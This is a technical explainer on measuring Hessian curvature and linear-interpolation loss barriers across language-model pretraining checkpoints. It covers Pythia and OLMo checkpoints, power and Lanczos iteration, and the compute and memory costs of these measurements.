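# Hessian eigenvalues and loss barriers between checkpoints as measures of training phases in language models

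## What are curvature, loss barriers and training phases?

A language model is a neural network whose behavior depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Pretraining is the long first part of its training, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers save copies of all the weights along the way, called checkpoints. Researchers can study how a model reached its final state by taking measurements on successive checkpoints. Curvature describes how quickly the slope of the model's error changes as the weights move a short distance from one checkpoint. A loss barrier is a rise in the error along the straight line between the weights of two checkpoints. Researchers have used both to divide training runs into phases, although they use the word "phase" in at least three different senses.

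### How pretraining moves the weights

The model receives its training text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the token that does come next had probability $p$, the loss at that position is $-\ln p$, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Uniform guessing over a typical vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 10.8.

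The model's loss, $L(\theta)$, is the average of the loss at many positions in the text, where $\theta$ is the full list of weights. It depends on the text as well as the weights, so anyone measuring curvature has to keep the text fixed. For example, *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) defines $L$ as the mean loss per token on a fixed set of mini-batches (small samples of text) that the model did not train on.

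Training lowers the loss in many small steps. At each step, the training program takes a sample of the training data, called a mini-batch, and computes the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to every weight. It then moves the weights a little way downhill. Because a mini-batch is only a sample, its gradient is a noisy estimate of the true slope. EleutherAI and its partners built the Pythia suite of models to study this process (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023). Each Pythia model was trained for 143,000 steps, with a mini-batch of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, at every step.

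The learning rate, $\eta$, sets how far each step goes. Biderman and colleagues used 0.001 for their Pythia model with 70 million weights and 0.00012 for the one with 12 billion. In plain gradient descent, each weight moves by $\eta$ times its gradient. Pythia, like most language models, was trained with Adam, which keeps running averages of each weight's gradient, $m$, and squared gradient, $v$. The weight then moves by roughly $\eta\, m/\sqrt{v}$. Suppose one weight's gradient hovers around 1 and another's around 0.01. Gradient descent moves the first weight a hundred times as far as the second, while Adam moves both by about $\eta$. Adam moves a weight less if its gradient keeps changing sign, because positive and negative gradients cancel in $m$, while the squared gradients averaged in $v$ are never negative.

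The learning rate follows a schedule, rising from near zero during a short warmup and falling later. The older cosine schedule lowers it from its peak to a small value along half a cosine wave, so the length of the run must be known in advance. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) gives this inflexibility as the reason for the newer warmup-stable-decay schedule, which holds the learning rate constant after warmup, often for weeks or months, and lowers it only at the end. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes training a Tamil-first language model, cites the practical benefit that a short decay can turn any checkpoint from the stable stage into a finished model.

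### Curvature and the Hessian

Close to a checkpoint, a simple formula approximates the loss. For a small change $\delta$ in the weights, the second-order Taylor expansion (also called the quadratic approximation) is

$$L(\theta+\delta) \approx L(\theta) + g^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta .$$

The middle term contains the gradient $g$, which gives the slope of the loss. The last term contains the Hessian $H$, which describes how the loss curves. $H$ is the square matrix of second derivatives, and its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the slope in weight $i$ changes as weight $j$ changes. Even the 70-million-weight Pythia model has a Hessian with about $5\times10^{15}$ entries, so nobody writes it out in full.

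Its eigenvectors and eigenvalues are a more useful description. An eigenvector is a direction $u$ with $Hu=\lambda u$: a move along $u$ changes the gradient along $u$ and nowhere else, at the rate $\lambda$, the eigenvalue. For a step of length $s$ along such a direction (with $u$ of length one), the approximation shrinks to

$$L(\theta+su) \approx L(\theta) + s\,g^{\top}u + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda s^2 .$$

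Take a model with only two weights, $x$ and $y$, and the loss $50x^2+0.5y^2$. The slopes are $100x$ and $y$, and the Hessian is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}100 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 100 and 1 along the $x$ and $y$ axes. At the minimum, $x=y=0$, the loss is zero. Moving $x$ by 0.1 raises it to 0.5, and moving $y$ by the same 0.1 raises it to 0.005. Doubling either move quadruples the rise. The landscape is a long narrow trough, steep across and nearly level along its floor, and the eigenvalue of 100 also limits how large a learning rate gradient descent can use before it overshoots by more at every step.

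Curvature and slope are different but easily confused. At $x=0$, $y=1$, the toy model has the same Hessian as at the minimum, but its loss is 0.5, and moving $y$ down by 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.405. All the remaining reduction in loss is along $y$, the flat direction.

In a real model, each eigenvector of the Hessian usually combines very many weights, but the signs of the eigenvalues mean the same as in the toy example. If an eigenvalue is positive, the loss curves upward along its eigenvector. If it is near zero, the loss changes along a nearly straight line. If it is negative, the loss curves downward, as $50x^2-0.5y^2$ does along $y$, so moving in that direction from a point with no slope lowers the loss. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness, and it measures the curvature in the direction where the loss curves upward most.

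Adam complicates this because it stretches some weights' steps and shrinks others'. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) therefore use a rescaled Hessian, $P^{-1/2}HP^{-1/2}$, where the matrix $P$ holds the factors by which Adam divides each weight's step. Suppose that $x$ and $y$ in the toy model are both about 1 away from the minimum. Their gradients then have sizes near 100 and 1. Adam divides by those sizes, so both eigenvalues of the rescaled Hessian are about 1, and the curvature is the same in both directions. This example favors Adam because the Hessian's eigenvectors line up with individual weights. The largest eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian is called the preconditioned sharpness, and for a model trained with Adam it can behave quite differently from plain sharpness.

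### The straight line between two checkpoints

The quadratic approximation is accurate only near the point where it is computed. Two checkpoints can be much further apart than that, so the Hessian at either one doesn't describe the loss between them. Two minima with the same Hessian eigenvalues may or may not have a loss barrier between them.

A more direct approach is to measure the loss at points between the two checkpoints. If their weights are $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, these points are the blends $(1-\alpha)\theta_A+\alpha\theta_B$, where $\alpha=0$ gives the first checkpoint, $\alpha=1$ gives the second, and $\alpha=0.5$ gives the average of the two values for every weight. The loss of several blends is evaluated on the same held-out text, without any further training. On a map where position stands for the weights and altitude for the loss, the blends lie on a straight line between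 the checkpoints. If both checkpoints are on the floor of the same valley, the loss stays low along the line. If a ridge crosses the line, the loss rises and then falls, and that rise is the loss barrier.

Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perplexity*, applied this to small language models (60 to 350 million weights), using pairs of checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. They interpret a flat, low curve as two checkpoints sharing one wide basin, and a sharp interior peak as a barrier between two basins. They also write that when the barrier is large, the optimizer must cross a region of high loss to get from one model to the other. That claim is too strong for two checkpoints of the same run, because training took a path with many turns between them, and a peak on the straight line does not rule out a low-loss path around it.

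The measured rises can be tiny or very large. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compares finished models rather than checkpoints of a single run, but its results show the scale. Between four base models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and their versions after post-training (the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant), the loss changed steadily along the line with no bump, and the two ends differed by only 0.04 to 0.09 nats. Between Qwen2.5-1.5B and two versions of it that had been pretrained further, one for code and one for mathematics, the loss rose by 6.7 to 7.8 nats along the line. A rise of that size would take a loss of 3 nats close to the loss from uniform guessing.

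### Three meanings of "phase"

In the plainest sense, a training phase is a stage of the learning-rate schedule, such as warmup, stable training or decay. Developers set the boundaries between these stages in a configuration file. The effect of a boundary on the model is harder to establish, because developers tend to change other things at the same time. In the Agaram run, the training loss dropped when the decay began, but the data mix also changed at that point and the text sequences grew from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens. *Agaram 2.5B* acknowledges that the loss curve cannot separate the effects of these three changes.

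"Phase" can also mean a regime of the optimizer, a stretch of training in which step size and curvature have a particular relation. These regimes arise without being programmed. According to Kalra and colleagues, sharpness under a constant learning rate typically falls early on and then climbs, which is called progressive sharpening. The climb ends when the learning rate is about as large as the local curvature allows. Sharpness then oscillates around that level, called the edge of stability. One stable stage of the schedule can thus contain two regimes. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) also describes an early move from sharp to flat terrain, but follows it with a late regime in which noise dominates.

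Training phases can also be defined by changes in what the model has learned. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared the predictions of more than 1,400 checkpoints with simple statistics of the training text. Early in training, the models' probabilities track how common each word is. Later they track how often it follows the previous word, and later still the counts of longer sequences, up to five words, the longest tested. The order was the same for three quite different network designs.

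Studies of Pythia alone have reported several such phases, at different training steps. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) found an abrupt change in the geometry of Pythia-1.4B's internal representations between steps 256 and 512, which they interpret as a phase transition. According to *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), work on the PolyPythias, which are repeat runs of Pythia from other random starting points, identifies an early learning phase, from about step 1,000 to 10,000, and a critical phase, from 10,000 to 100,000. Biderman and colleagues reported a "phase change" after step 65,000, when models with at least 2.8 billion weights began to do better on questions whose terms were frequent in the training data. These results are compatible because each concerns a different property.

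Parts of a single skill can develop at different times in training. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave Pythia-1B at step 1,000 the words "The keys to the cabinet". The model ranked the wrong verb, "is", above "are". When they decoded the same internal state with the final checkpoint's output layer, which turns internal states into words, "are" ranked higher. The internal state already contained the information needed to choose the right verb, but the output layer at step 1,000 did not yet decode it correctly.

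A diagnostic may detect one kind of phase and miss the others. One example is OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2). Its 7-billion-parameter model finished with a short "mid-training" stage on selected data. Kalra and colleagues found that, five billion tokens into that stage, the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, jumped from 25% to 58% at one checkpoint. Their curvature measure, which is related to sharpness but takes less compute, rose throughout mid-training, and they describe no break in it that matches the jump. The learning rate was falling throughout the stage, and that alone can let sharpness rise. The curvature was following the learning-rate schedule and the optimizer, and detecting the change in mathematical ability required testing the model on mathematics problems.

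### The public checkpoints

Few groups can afford to pretrain a large model just to measure it, so most of this work uses checkpoints that others have released, usually those of Pythia or the OLMo family.

| Series | Length of the run | Saved checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million to 12 billion weights | 143,000 steps, 300 billion tokens | 154 per model: step 0; steps 1, 2, 4 and so on to 512; then every 1,000 steps |
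| OLMo 2 7B, main stage | 928,646 steps, 3.9 trillion tokens | At least every 1,000 steps, with a few before step 1,000 |
| OLMo 2 1B, early re-run | 37,000 steps | Every 1,000 steps |
| Olmo 3 7B, main stage | 1,413,814 steps | None between steps 0 and 1,000 |

The first OLMo models came with more than 500 checkpoints, at intervals of 1,000 steps, according to *OLMo* (2024). According to AI2's *OLMo* code repository, OLMo 2 checkpoints are also available at least every 1,000 steps. But the original release of the 1B model seems to have had fewer early in training. The page for AI2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* lists only steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 as common to that release and a denser series, which AI2 made later from the same starting weights. AI2 warns that the denser series is not identical to the original run.

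The spacing between checkpoints limits which changes a study can detect. An interval of 1,000 steps is only 0.7% of a Pythia run and about 0.1% of the main stage of OLMo 2 7B, but it is too coarse for the start of training. A series that goes straight from step 0 to step 1,000 would miss the jump that Song and colleagues found between steps 256 and 512. Olmo 3 has this gap, so He and colleagues, who needed the region around step 1,000, rejected it. They also rejected TinyLlama, whose first intermediate checkpoint is at step 5,000, and SmolLM3, which has one every 40,000 steps, or about 94 billion tokens.

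Pythia and OLMo 2 both used cosine learning rate schedules, as *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) notes, so neither has a long stretch at a constant learning rate, and evidence about stable training has to come from other runs. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) warmed the 7B model up over 2,000 steps, then let the learning rate fall along the cosine for the rest of the main stage. They then ran mid-training three times from the same checkpoint, with the data in a different order each time, and brought the learning rate down to zero in each run. The three resulting models are well suited to testing for loss barriers because they share the main stage of training and then diverge.

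A checkpoint in the narrow sense also lacks Adam's running averages, which are needed to compute the preconditioned sharpness. Kalra and colleagues did not have these averages for OLMo 2 7B, so they rebuilt them by feeding the model 100 steps' worth of data without updating its weights.

Model size is the remaining obstacle to measuring curvature. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports the true sharpness along the public checkpoints of Pythia-14m, a very small model added to the suite later, and treats the exact Hessian spectrum of a billion-weight model as computationally infeasible.

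## How are the largest Hessian eigenvalues of a language model computed, and at what cost?

A model with one billion weights has a Hessian with $10^9\times10^9=10^{18}$ entries. Storing them all at four bytes each would take 4 exabytes, the total memory of 50 million GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. A program can instead compute the Hessian's product with a vector without building the matrix. Each product is a list of only a billion numbers, and about a hundred products are usually enough to find the largest eigenvalue.

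### Multiplying by the Hessian without storing it

The Hessian-vector product $Hv$ describes how the gradient changes as the weights move in the direction $v$. To compute it, multiply the gradient $g$ by $v$, which gives a single number, $g^{\top}v=\sum_j g_j v_j$. Then differentiate that number with respect to each weight $\theta_i$. The vector $v$ is constant, so

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_i}\sum_j g_j v_j=\sum_j \frac{\partial g_j}{\partial\theta_i}\,v_j=\sum_j H_{ij}v_j=(Hv)_i .$$

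The product of the Hessian and a fixed vector $v$ is the gradient of $g^{\top}v$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss, so an ordinary gradient computation can produce it. In the toy model with loss $50x^2+0.5y^2$, the gradient is $g=(100x,\,y)$. For $v=(1,1)$, $g^{\top}v$ is $100x+y$, and its gradient is $(100,1)$, which equals the Hessian $\mathrm{diag}(100,1)$ times $v$.

*Hessian Surgery* (2026), which applies this to an image classifier, puts the compute for a Hessian-vector product at two passes of backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients. The second pass takes more compute because it differentiates through the first. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts the matrix multiplications in a linear layer, the kind of component that uses most of a language model's compute. A gradient takes three and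 a Hessian-vector product about nine, so one product takes roughly as much compute as three gradients on the same text.

The same method works for other curvature matrices with small changes. For the preconditioned sharpness, the program divides each entry of $v$ by the square root of Adam's factor for that weight, multiplies the result by $H$, and divides by the same square roots again. The Gauss-Newton matrix is the Hessian of the loss when a linear approximation replaces the network. To multiply $v$ by this matrix, the program multiplies it by the derivatives of the model's outputs, then by the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs, then by the transposed output derivatives.

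Nested differentiation can fail because of how most language models compute attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens. They use fused kernels such as FlashAttention, which are GPU programs that avoid storing large intermediate results. These kernels usually include hand-written code for the first derivative but not the second, so the second pass stops with an error. Plain attention code supports second derivatives, but its memory use grows with the square of the sequence length.

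The alternative is to use gradients alone, with the finite-difference formula

$$Hv\approx\frac{g(\theta+\varepsilon v)-g(\theta-\varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) estimates Hessian-vector products from the difference between two gradients because this method also works for models too big for one GPU. Each GPU shifts its own share of the weights by $\varepsilon v$, and the usual training code computes the gradients. The method needs two gradients instead of three, but it adds a new source of error. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, the curvature changes between the two points. If it is too small, the two gradients are nearly equal and their difference is mostly rounding error.

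Granziol and Juarev derived the $\varepsilon$ that gives the best compromise. For 32-bit numbers it is $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$, with typical errors around $10^{-5}$. For bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, it is about $10^{-1}$, with errors around $10^{-2}$. Their experiment on Pythia-160M only partly agrees. Large eigenvalues were clearly separated from the rest for $\varepsilon$ between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$, but at $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-2}$ the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. Anyone using finite differences therefore has to try several values of $\varepsilon$ and check that the result stays about the same.

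### Power iteration

The simplest way to get from products to an eigenvalue is to start with a random vector of length one, multiply it by $H$, rescale the result to length one, and repeat. At each step, $v^{\top}Hv$ is the current estimate of the eigenvalue. Take

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are 4, along $(1,1)$, and 2, along $(1,-1)$. Starting from $(1,0)$, three steps give:

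| Step | $v$ | $Hv$ | Estimate $v^{\top}Hv$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (3, 1) | 3 |
| 2 | (0.949, 0.316) | (3.162, 1.897) | 3.6 |
| 3 | (0.857, 0.514) | (3.087, 2.401) | 3.88 |

The starting vector is an equal mix of the two eigenvectors. Each multiplication stretches one part by 4 and the other by 2, so the unwanted part halves relative to the wanted one. The estimate is an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by the squares of these parts, so it can never exceed the largest eigenvalue. Its speed of convergence depends on the ratio between the eigenvalues. If they were 4 and 3.9, the relative size of the unwanted part would take about 27 steps to halve.

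Power iteration converges to the eigenvalue with the largest magnitude, whether positive or negative. If the eigenvalues are 4 and −5, it finds −5, although the sharpness is 4. *Training on the Edge of Stability Is Caused by Layerwise Jacobian Alignment* (2024) reports that this method occasionally returned a negative eigenvalue. The problem can be common in language models. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026), Meterez, Nair and colleagues trained a small language model with several batch sizes and examined its preconditioned Hessian. The negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as the positive ones at 64 sequences per batch, and much larger at 1,024. Using $Hv+cv$ in place of $Hv$ fixes the problem by adding a constant $c$ to every eigenvalue. With $c=5$, the eigenvalues 4 and −5 become 9 and 0, power iteration finds 9, and subtracting 5 gives the sharpness.

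Researchers can follow sharpness through a training run by starting each measurement from the eigenvector of the previous one. The 2024 paper found that one to three iterations were then generally enough. In *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining*, Fan and Jaggi (2023) used power iteration every 200 steps to track the sharpness of a model with 124 million weights. They reduced the computation by averaging the Hessian over only 50 validation examples from each of seven text domains and by leaving out the attention matrices.

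Leaving out weights can lower the largest eigenvalue but not raise it, because this eigenvalue, the sharpness, is the largest value of $u^{\top}Hu$ over all directions $u$ of length one, and fewer weights mean fewer directions. *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (Schioppa, 2024) compared the top ten eigenvalues of GPT-2's full Hessian with those of single layers. Even after the best linear rescaling, the single-layer values were off by about 20% or more. Granziol and Juarev also found strong coupling between layers. When they computed Hessian-vector products for Qwen-0.6B using only the curvature within each of its 28 layers, the error averaged 94% of the size of the true product. They used random vectors, so their test concerns the Hessian as a whole more than its top eigenvector, but it doesn't support computing sharpness layer by layer.

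### Lanczos iteration

Power iteration throws away every vector except the latest. Lanczos iteration makes use of all of them. It starts from a random vector $q_1$ of length one, and step $j$ goes as follows:

1. Compute the product $z=Hq_j$.
2. Record $\alpha_j=q_j^{\top}z$.
3. Subtract from $z$ its components along $q_j$ and $q_{j-1}$.
4. Record the length of what is left, $\beta_j$, and divide by it to get $q_{j+1}$.

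After $m$ steps, the $\alpha$ values form the diagonal of an $m\times m$ matrix $T$, and the $\beta$ values fill the entries directly above and below the diagonal. All other entries are zero. The eigenvalues of $T$, called Ritz values, approximate eigenvalues of $H$, and $T$ is small enough that a laptop can compute them.

In the example, $q_1=(1,0)$ gives $z=(3,1)$, so $\alpha_1=3$. Subtracting $3q_1$ leaves $(0,1)$, so $\beta_1=1$ and $q_2=(0,1)$. The next product is $(1,3)$, which gives $\alpha_2=3$. $T$ then equals $H$, with eigenvalues 4 and 2. Two products are enough to find the largest eigenvalue exactly, whereas power iteration reached only 3.88 after three.

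A real model has far more dimensions than steps, so the match is not exact. But the largest Ritz value is the maximum of $u^{\top}Hu$ over all unit vectors $u$ that are combinations of $q_1,\dots,q_m$, so it is at least as good an estimate as power iteration gives with the same start and the same number of products. The smallest Ritz value likewise estimates the smallest eigenvalue, so Lanczos distinguishes large positive eigenvalues from large negative ones. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, chose Lanczos for this reason and ran 100 steps. An older study of image classifiers, *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning* (2021), needed 200 steps for one network because its top eigenvalue was very close to those below it.

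The $m$ Ritz values are spread across the whole spectrum, so they should not be read as the top $m$ eigenvalues. *Deep Curvature Suite* (2019), which accompanies a software package of the same name, reports a test with 30 Lanczos steps on a matrix with 10,000 rows. The Ritz values followed the shape of the spectrum down to the most negative eigenvalue. The paper also criticizes code that adds a constant to the eigenvalues and then runs Lanczos again to find the smallest one. This shift is useful in power iteration but not in Lanczos, where the vectors $q_j$ span the same space as before.

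### Estimating the whole spectrum

A Lanczos run can also estimate how all the eigenvalues are distributed, because its Ritz values spread over the whole spectrum. This method is called stochastic Lanczos quadrature, and *WinQ* (2026) and several other recent papers use it on language models.

Any starting vector $v$ of length one is a combination of the eigenvectors $u_i$ of $H$, with shares $(v^{\top}u_i)^2$ that add up to one. If $v$ is random and the model has $p$ parameters, each share is $1/p$ on average. Lanczos gives each Ritz value a weight equal to the square of the first entry in the matching eigenvector of $T$. This weight approximates the combined share of the eigenvalues that the Ritz value represents. In the $2\times2$ example, both weights are 0.5, so half of the eigenvalues are near 4 and half near 2. In a model with a billion parameters, a Ritz value with weight 0.001 represents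 about a million eigenvalues.

The approximation has the same average value, average square and so on, up to the power $2m-1$, as the true share-weighted distribution. It still depends on the random start, and researchers usually reduce this variation by averaging several runs. Meterez and colleagues found a single random start sufficient, because each Ritz value in the crowded part of the spectrum already averages over a large block of eigenvalues.

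They also give a rule of thumb that $m$ steps of Lanczos can resolve eigenvalues down to about $\lambda_1/m^2$, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue. A hundred steps can therefore resolve eigenvalues about 10,000 times smaller than $\lambda_1$, and 1,200 steps can resolve eigenvalues about 1.4 million times smaller. If the Hessian has large negative eigenvalues, Lanczos has to work inward from both ends of the spectrum, which effectively halves $m$, according to Meterez and colleagues.

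### Rounding errors and the memory they cost

In exact arithmetic, Lanczos needs only the last two vectors to compute the next one, because the new vector is automatically perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Rounding errors destroy this perpendicularity. Once a Ritz value has converged, small components of its eigenvector reappear in later vectors, and multiplying by $H$ amplifies them. The algorithm then finds the same eigenvalue again, so the estimated spectrum contains duplicates called ghost eigenvalues. Meterez and colleagues observed that the two-vector method lost accuracy at around 100 steps, and that higher numerical precision did not help.

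The cure is to keep every vector and, at each step, subtract from the new one its components along all the others. This is reorthogonalization, and the memory it takes grows with both the size of the model and the number of steps. In 32-bit numbers:

| Weights in the model | One vector | 100 vectors | 1,200 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 168 million | 0.7 GB | 67 GB | 0.8 TB |
| 1 billion | 4 GB | 400 GB | 4.8 TB |
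| 7 billion | 28 GB | 2.8 TB | 34 TB |
| 120 billion | 480 GB | 48 TB | 576 TB |

The top right entry is for the case that Meterez and colleagues ran. They report about 750 GB of memory spread over 16 H100 GPUs, which matches the entry if a gigabyte is $2^{30}$ bytes.

Storing the vectors in 16 bits would halve these numbers, but the evidence on whether that is safe is mixed. Meterez and colleagues lost accuracy with the 16-bit format fp16 and gained nothing by going from 32 to 64 bits. Granziol and Juarev found bfloat16 storage sufficient on Pythia-160M, with only a slight broadening of the largest eigenvalues at $\varepsilon=10^{-3}$, but they were interested in the isolated large eigenvalues, not in a tail a million times smaller. Bfloat16 may also suit this job better than fp16 because it handles much smaller numbers, although it has fewer digits. A unit vector spread evenly over 168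 million weights has entries of about $8\times10^{-5}$, close to the point where fp16 starts losing digits ($6\times10^{-5}$).

Schioppa saves much more memory by sketching. A random projection shrinks each vector to about a million numbers while nearly preserving lengths, and the eigenvalue algorithm then works on a Hessian compressed the same way. For GPT-2 Large, which has 770 million weights, this reduces the memory needed to store a thousand vectors from 3 TB to about 4 GB. In his tests on GPT-2, even much smaller sketches gave eigenvalues with an average error below 5%. Sketching does not reduce the compute needed for each Hessian-vector product, which still requires running the full model.

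### The effect of the text sample

The Hessian in these formulas is an average over text, but a measurement uses only a sample of that text. The largest eigenvalue of a mini-batch Hessian is on average higher than that of the full Hessian, and the smallest is lower, so averaging the eigenvalues from many mini-batches does not remove the error.

Let $u^*$ be the top eigenvector of the true Hessian $H$, and let $H_B$ be the Hessian on one mini-batch. The largest eigenvalue of $H_B$ is the maximum of $u^{\top}H_Bu$ over all directions, so it is at least as large as the value in the particular direction $u^*$. Averaging over mini-batches turns $H_B$ into $H$:

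$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_{\max}(H_B)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[u^{*\top}H_B\,u^*\big]=u^{*\top}H\,u^*=\lambda_{\max}(H).$$

This follows from Jensen's inequality because $\lambda_{\max}$ is a convex function of the matrix. The same argument with the signs reversed applies to the smallest eigenvalue. As an extreme example, suppose half of the mini-batches have curvatures 3 and −1 along two axes, and the other half have −1 and 3. The average curvature is 1 along both axes, but every mini-batch has a largest eigenvalue of 3 and a smallest of −1.

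Cai and colleagues ran Lanczos on the preconditioned Hessian of a language model at one checkpoint, using ten separate mini-batches. The largest eigenvalues were similar across mini-batches and their eigenvectors pointed in nearly the same direction, so the bias in the largest eigenvalues must have been small. The smallest eigenvalues varied a lot, and their eigenvectors were almost perpendicular to each other. Each mini-batch had its own direction of strong negative curvature, and most of that curvature would vanish when averaged over mini-batches.

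The largest eigenvalue can be estimated from a large enough sample of the data. Meterez and colleagues found no significant difference between using 10 million and 100 million tokens, even deep in the tail of the spectrum. Granziol and Juarev increased the sample from 1,000 to 30,000 examples on Pythia-160M and saw no meaningful change. For fine-tuning, where the text is more uniform, *Learning Rate Matters* found that about 500 examples were sufficient.

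For the smallest eigenvalue, Cai and colleagues developed a stochastic power iteration that draws a new mini-batch at every step. Let $A$ be the matrix of interest, in their case the preconditioned Hessian plus a small constant for weight decay (a steady pull of the weights toward zero). They choose a trial value $s$ and a small step size $\gamma$, and repeat

$$x\;\leftarrow\;x-\gamma\,(A_B+sI)\,x$$

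with a fresh mini-batch $B$ each time. Because the mini-batches are independent, the average of $x$ evolves as if every step had used the true $A$. If the smallest eigenvalue of $A$ is below $-s$, then $A+sI$ has a negative eigenvalue, and the part of $x$ along its eigenvector grows exponentially. If not, the average of $x$ stays bounded. A vector that outgrows a preset limit is therefore evidence that the negative curvature is stronger than $s$.

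Repeated halving of the search range then closes in on the answer. Suppose the true smallest eigenvalue is −5 and the search covers $s$ from 0 to 16. A trial at 8 shows no growth, one at 4 shows growth, and one at 6 shows none, so the eigenvalue lies between −6 and −4. For $N$ trials of up to $T$ steps each, starting from the range 0 to $\Lambda$, Cai and colleagues prove that with high probability the error is at most

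$$O\big(\gamma\log 2N\big)+O\!\left(\frac{1}{\gamma T}\right)+\frac{\Lambda}{2^{N}}.$$

The terms come from mini-batch noise and from stopping after $T$ steps and $N$ halvings. Removing the noise term requires shrinking $\gamma$ as well as taking more steps. The proof also assumes that the smallest eigenvalue is negative and lies within the search range, and that the starting vector, Adam's running average of the gradient, has some component along the corresponding eigenvector.

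This method is fairly imprecise at the experiments' settings, which were 100 steps for the smallest model and 50 for the larger ones. Because $\gamma$ can be at most $1/(\lambda_{\max}+\Lambda)$, the middle term is at least 1% or 2% of the largest eigenvalue, before any hidden constants. The negative eigenvalues measured after warmup were less than 10% of the largest eigenvalue in magnitude. The measurements are therefore credible for the sign and rough size of the negative curvature, but not for small changes between checkpoints.

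The choice of text matters as well as the amount. The weights that represent a very rare word have had almost no recent gradient, so Adam divides their steps by a number close to zero. If that word appears in the measurement sample, its weights can dominate the largest eigenvalues of the preconditioned Hessian. To prevent this, Cai and colleagues trained with a vocabulary of only 8,192 tokens and dropped every measurement sequence that contained any of 72 rare tokens. They also dropped sequences that repeated an uncommon token more than 32 times, and kept 94% of the text overall. Without a similar precaution, the preconditioned sharpness of a public model with a vocabulary of 50,000 may partly reflect rare words.

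### Clustered top eigenvalues

When several of the largest eigenvalues are almost equal, the choice of solver affects the result. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) gives an example from a tiny one-block transformer trained with plain full-batch gradient descent. The theoretical stability limit for the sharpness is $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In 26 runs, between two and six eigenvalues were above that limit at the same time, and the largest exceeded it by 5% to 14%. The eigenvalues kept changing order, so the top eigenvectors at consecutive training steps were nearly perpendicular, with a median angle of 86 degrees.

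Starting power iteration from the previous eigenvector works poorly when the top eigenvector changes quickly. Suppose the top two eigenvalues are 4 and 3.9 and have just swapped places, leaving the old top eigenvector 86 degrees from the new one. After three iterations the estimated eigenvalue is still 3.90, and it takes about 105 iterations for the new top eigenvector to make up half of the estimated vector. In Farid's runs, power iteration started this way underestimated how far the sharpness was above the limit. The advice that one to three iterations are enough assumes that the eigenvectors change slowly, as they did in the 2024 study that gave it.

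The error in the eigenvalue is at most about the width of the cluster. That hardly matters for tracking a tenfold change in sharpness over a training run, but it matters a great deal for telling whether sharpness is exactly $2/\eta$ or 10% above it. Clustering affects eigenvectors more. If two eigenvalues are equal, any linear combination of their eigenvectors is also an eigenvector, so there is no single top eigenvector to compare between checkpoints, and only the space spanned by the whole cluster's eigenvectors is worth comparing. It isn't clear how often the top eigenvalues cluster in ordinary pretraining with Adam. In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, the top eigenvectors agreed closely across mini-batches, which suggests that the top eigenvalue of that checkpoint was well separated from the rest.

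Stopping the solver before it converges gives a sharpness that is too low, and using too little text gives one that is too high on average. These errors can cancel, so a plausible value doesn't show that either setting was adequate. The reliable check is to increase the number of solver steps and the amount of text separately.

### What the measurements cost

The most thorough spectra of a language model so far come from Meterez and colleagues, who used 1,200 Lanczos steps and 10 million tokens per matrix-vector product on a model with 168 million weights. One Lanczos run therefore processes $1{,}200\times10$ million $=12$ billion tokens, compared with 3 billion for training the model. If each product takes as much compute as three gradients, one Lanczos run takes about twelve times the compute of training. For their training runs with a cosine schedule, they used two starting vectors for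 each of four curvature matrices at nine checkpoints, for a total of 72 Lanczos runs and 864 billion tokens.

Most of that compute goes into the tail of the spectrum, and measuring sharpness alone takes far less. With 100 steps and 10 million tokens per Hessian-vector product, measuring sharpness passes 1 billion tokens through the model and takes as much compute as training on 3 billion. For a Pythia model, trained on 300 billion tokens, this is 1% of the training compute. Measuring all 154 checkpoints would still take as much compute as one and a half training runs, which is why studies use only a few checkpoints, less text or very small models.

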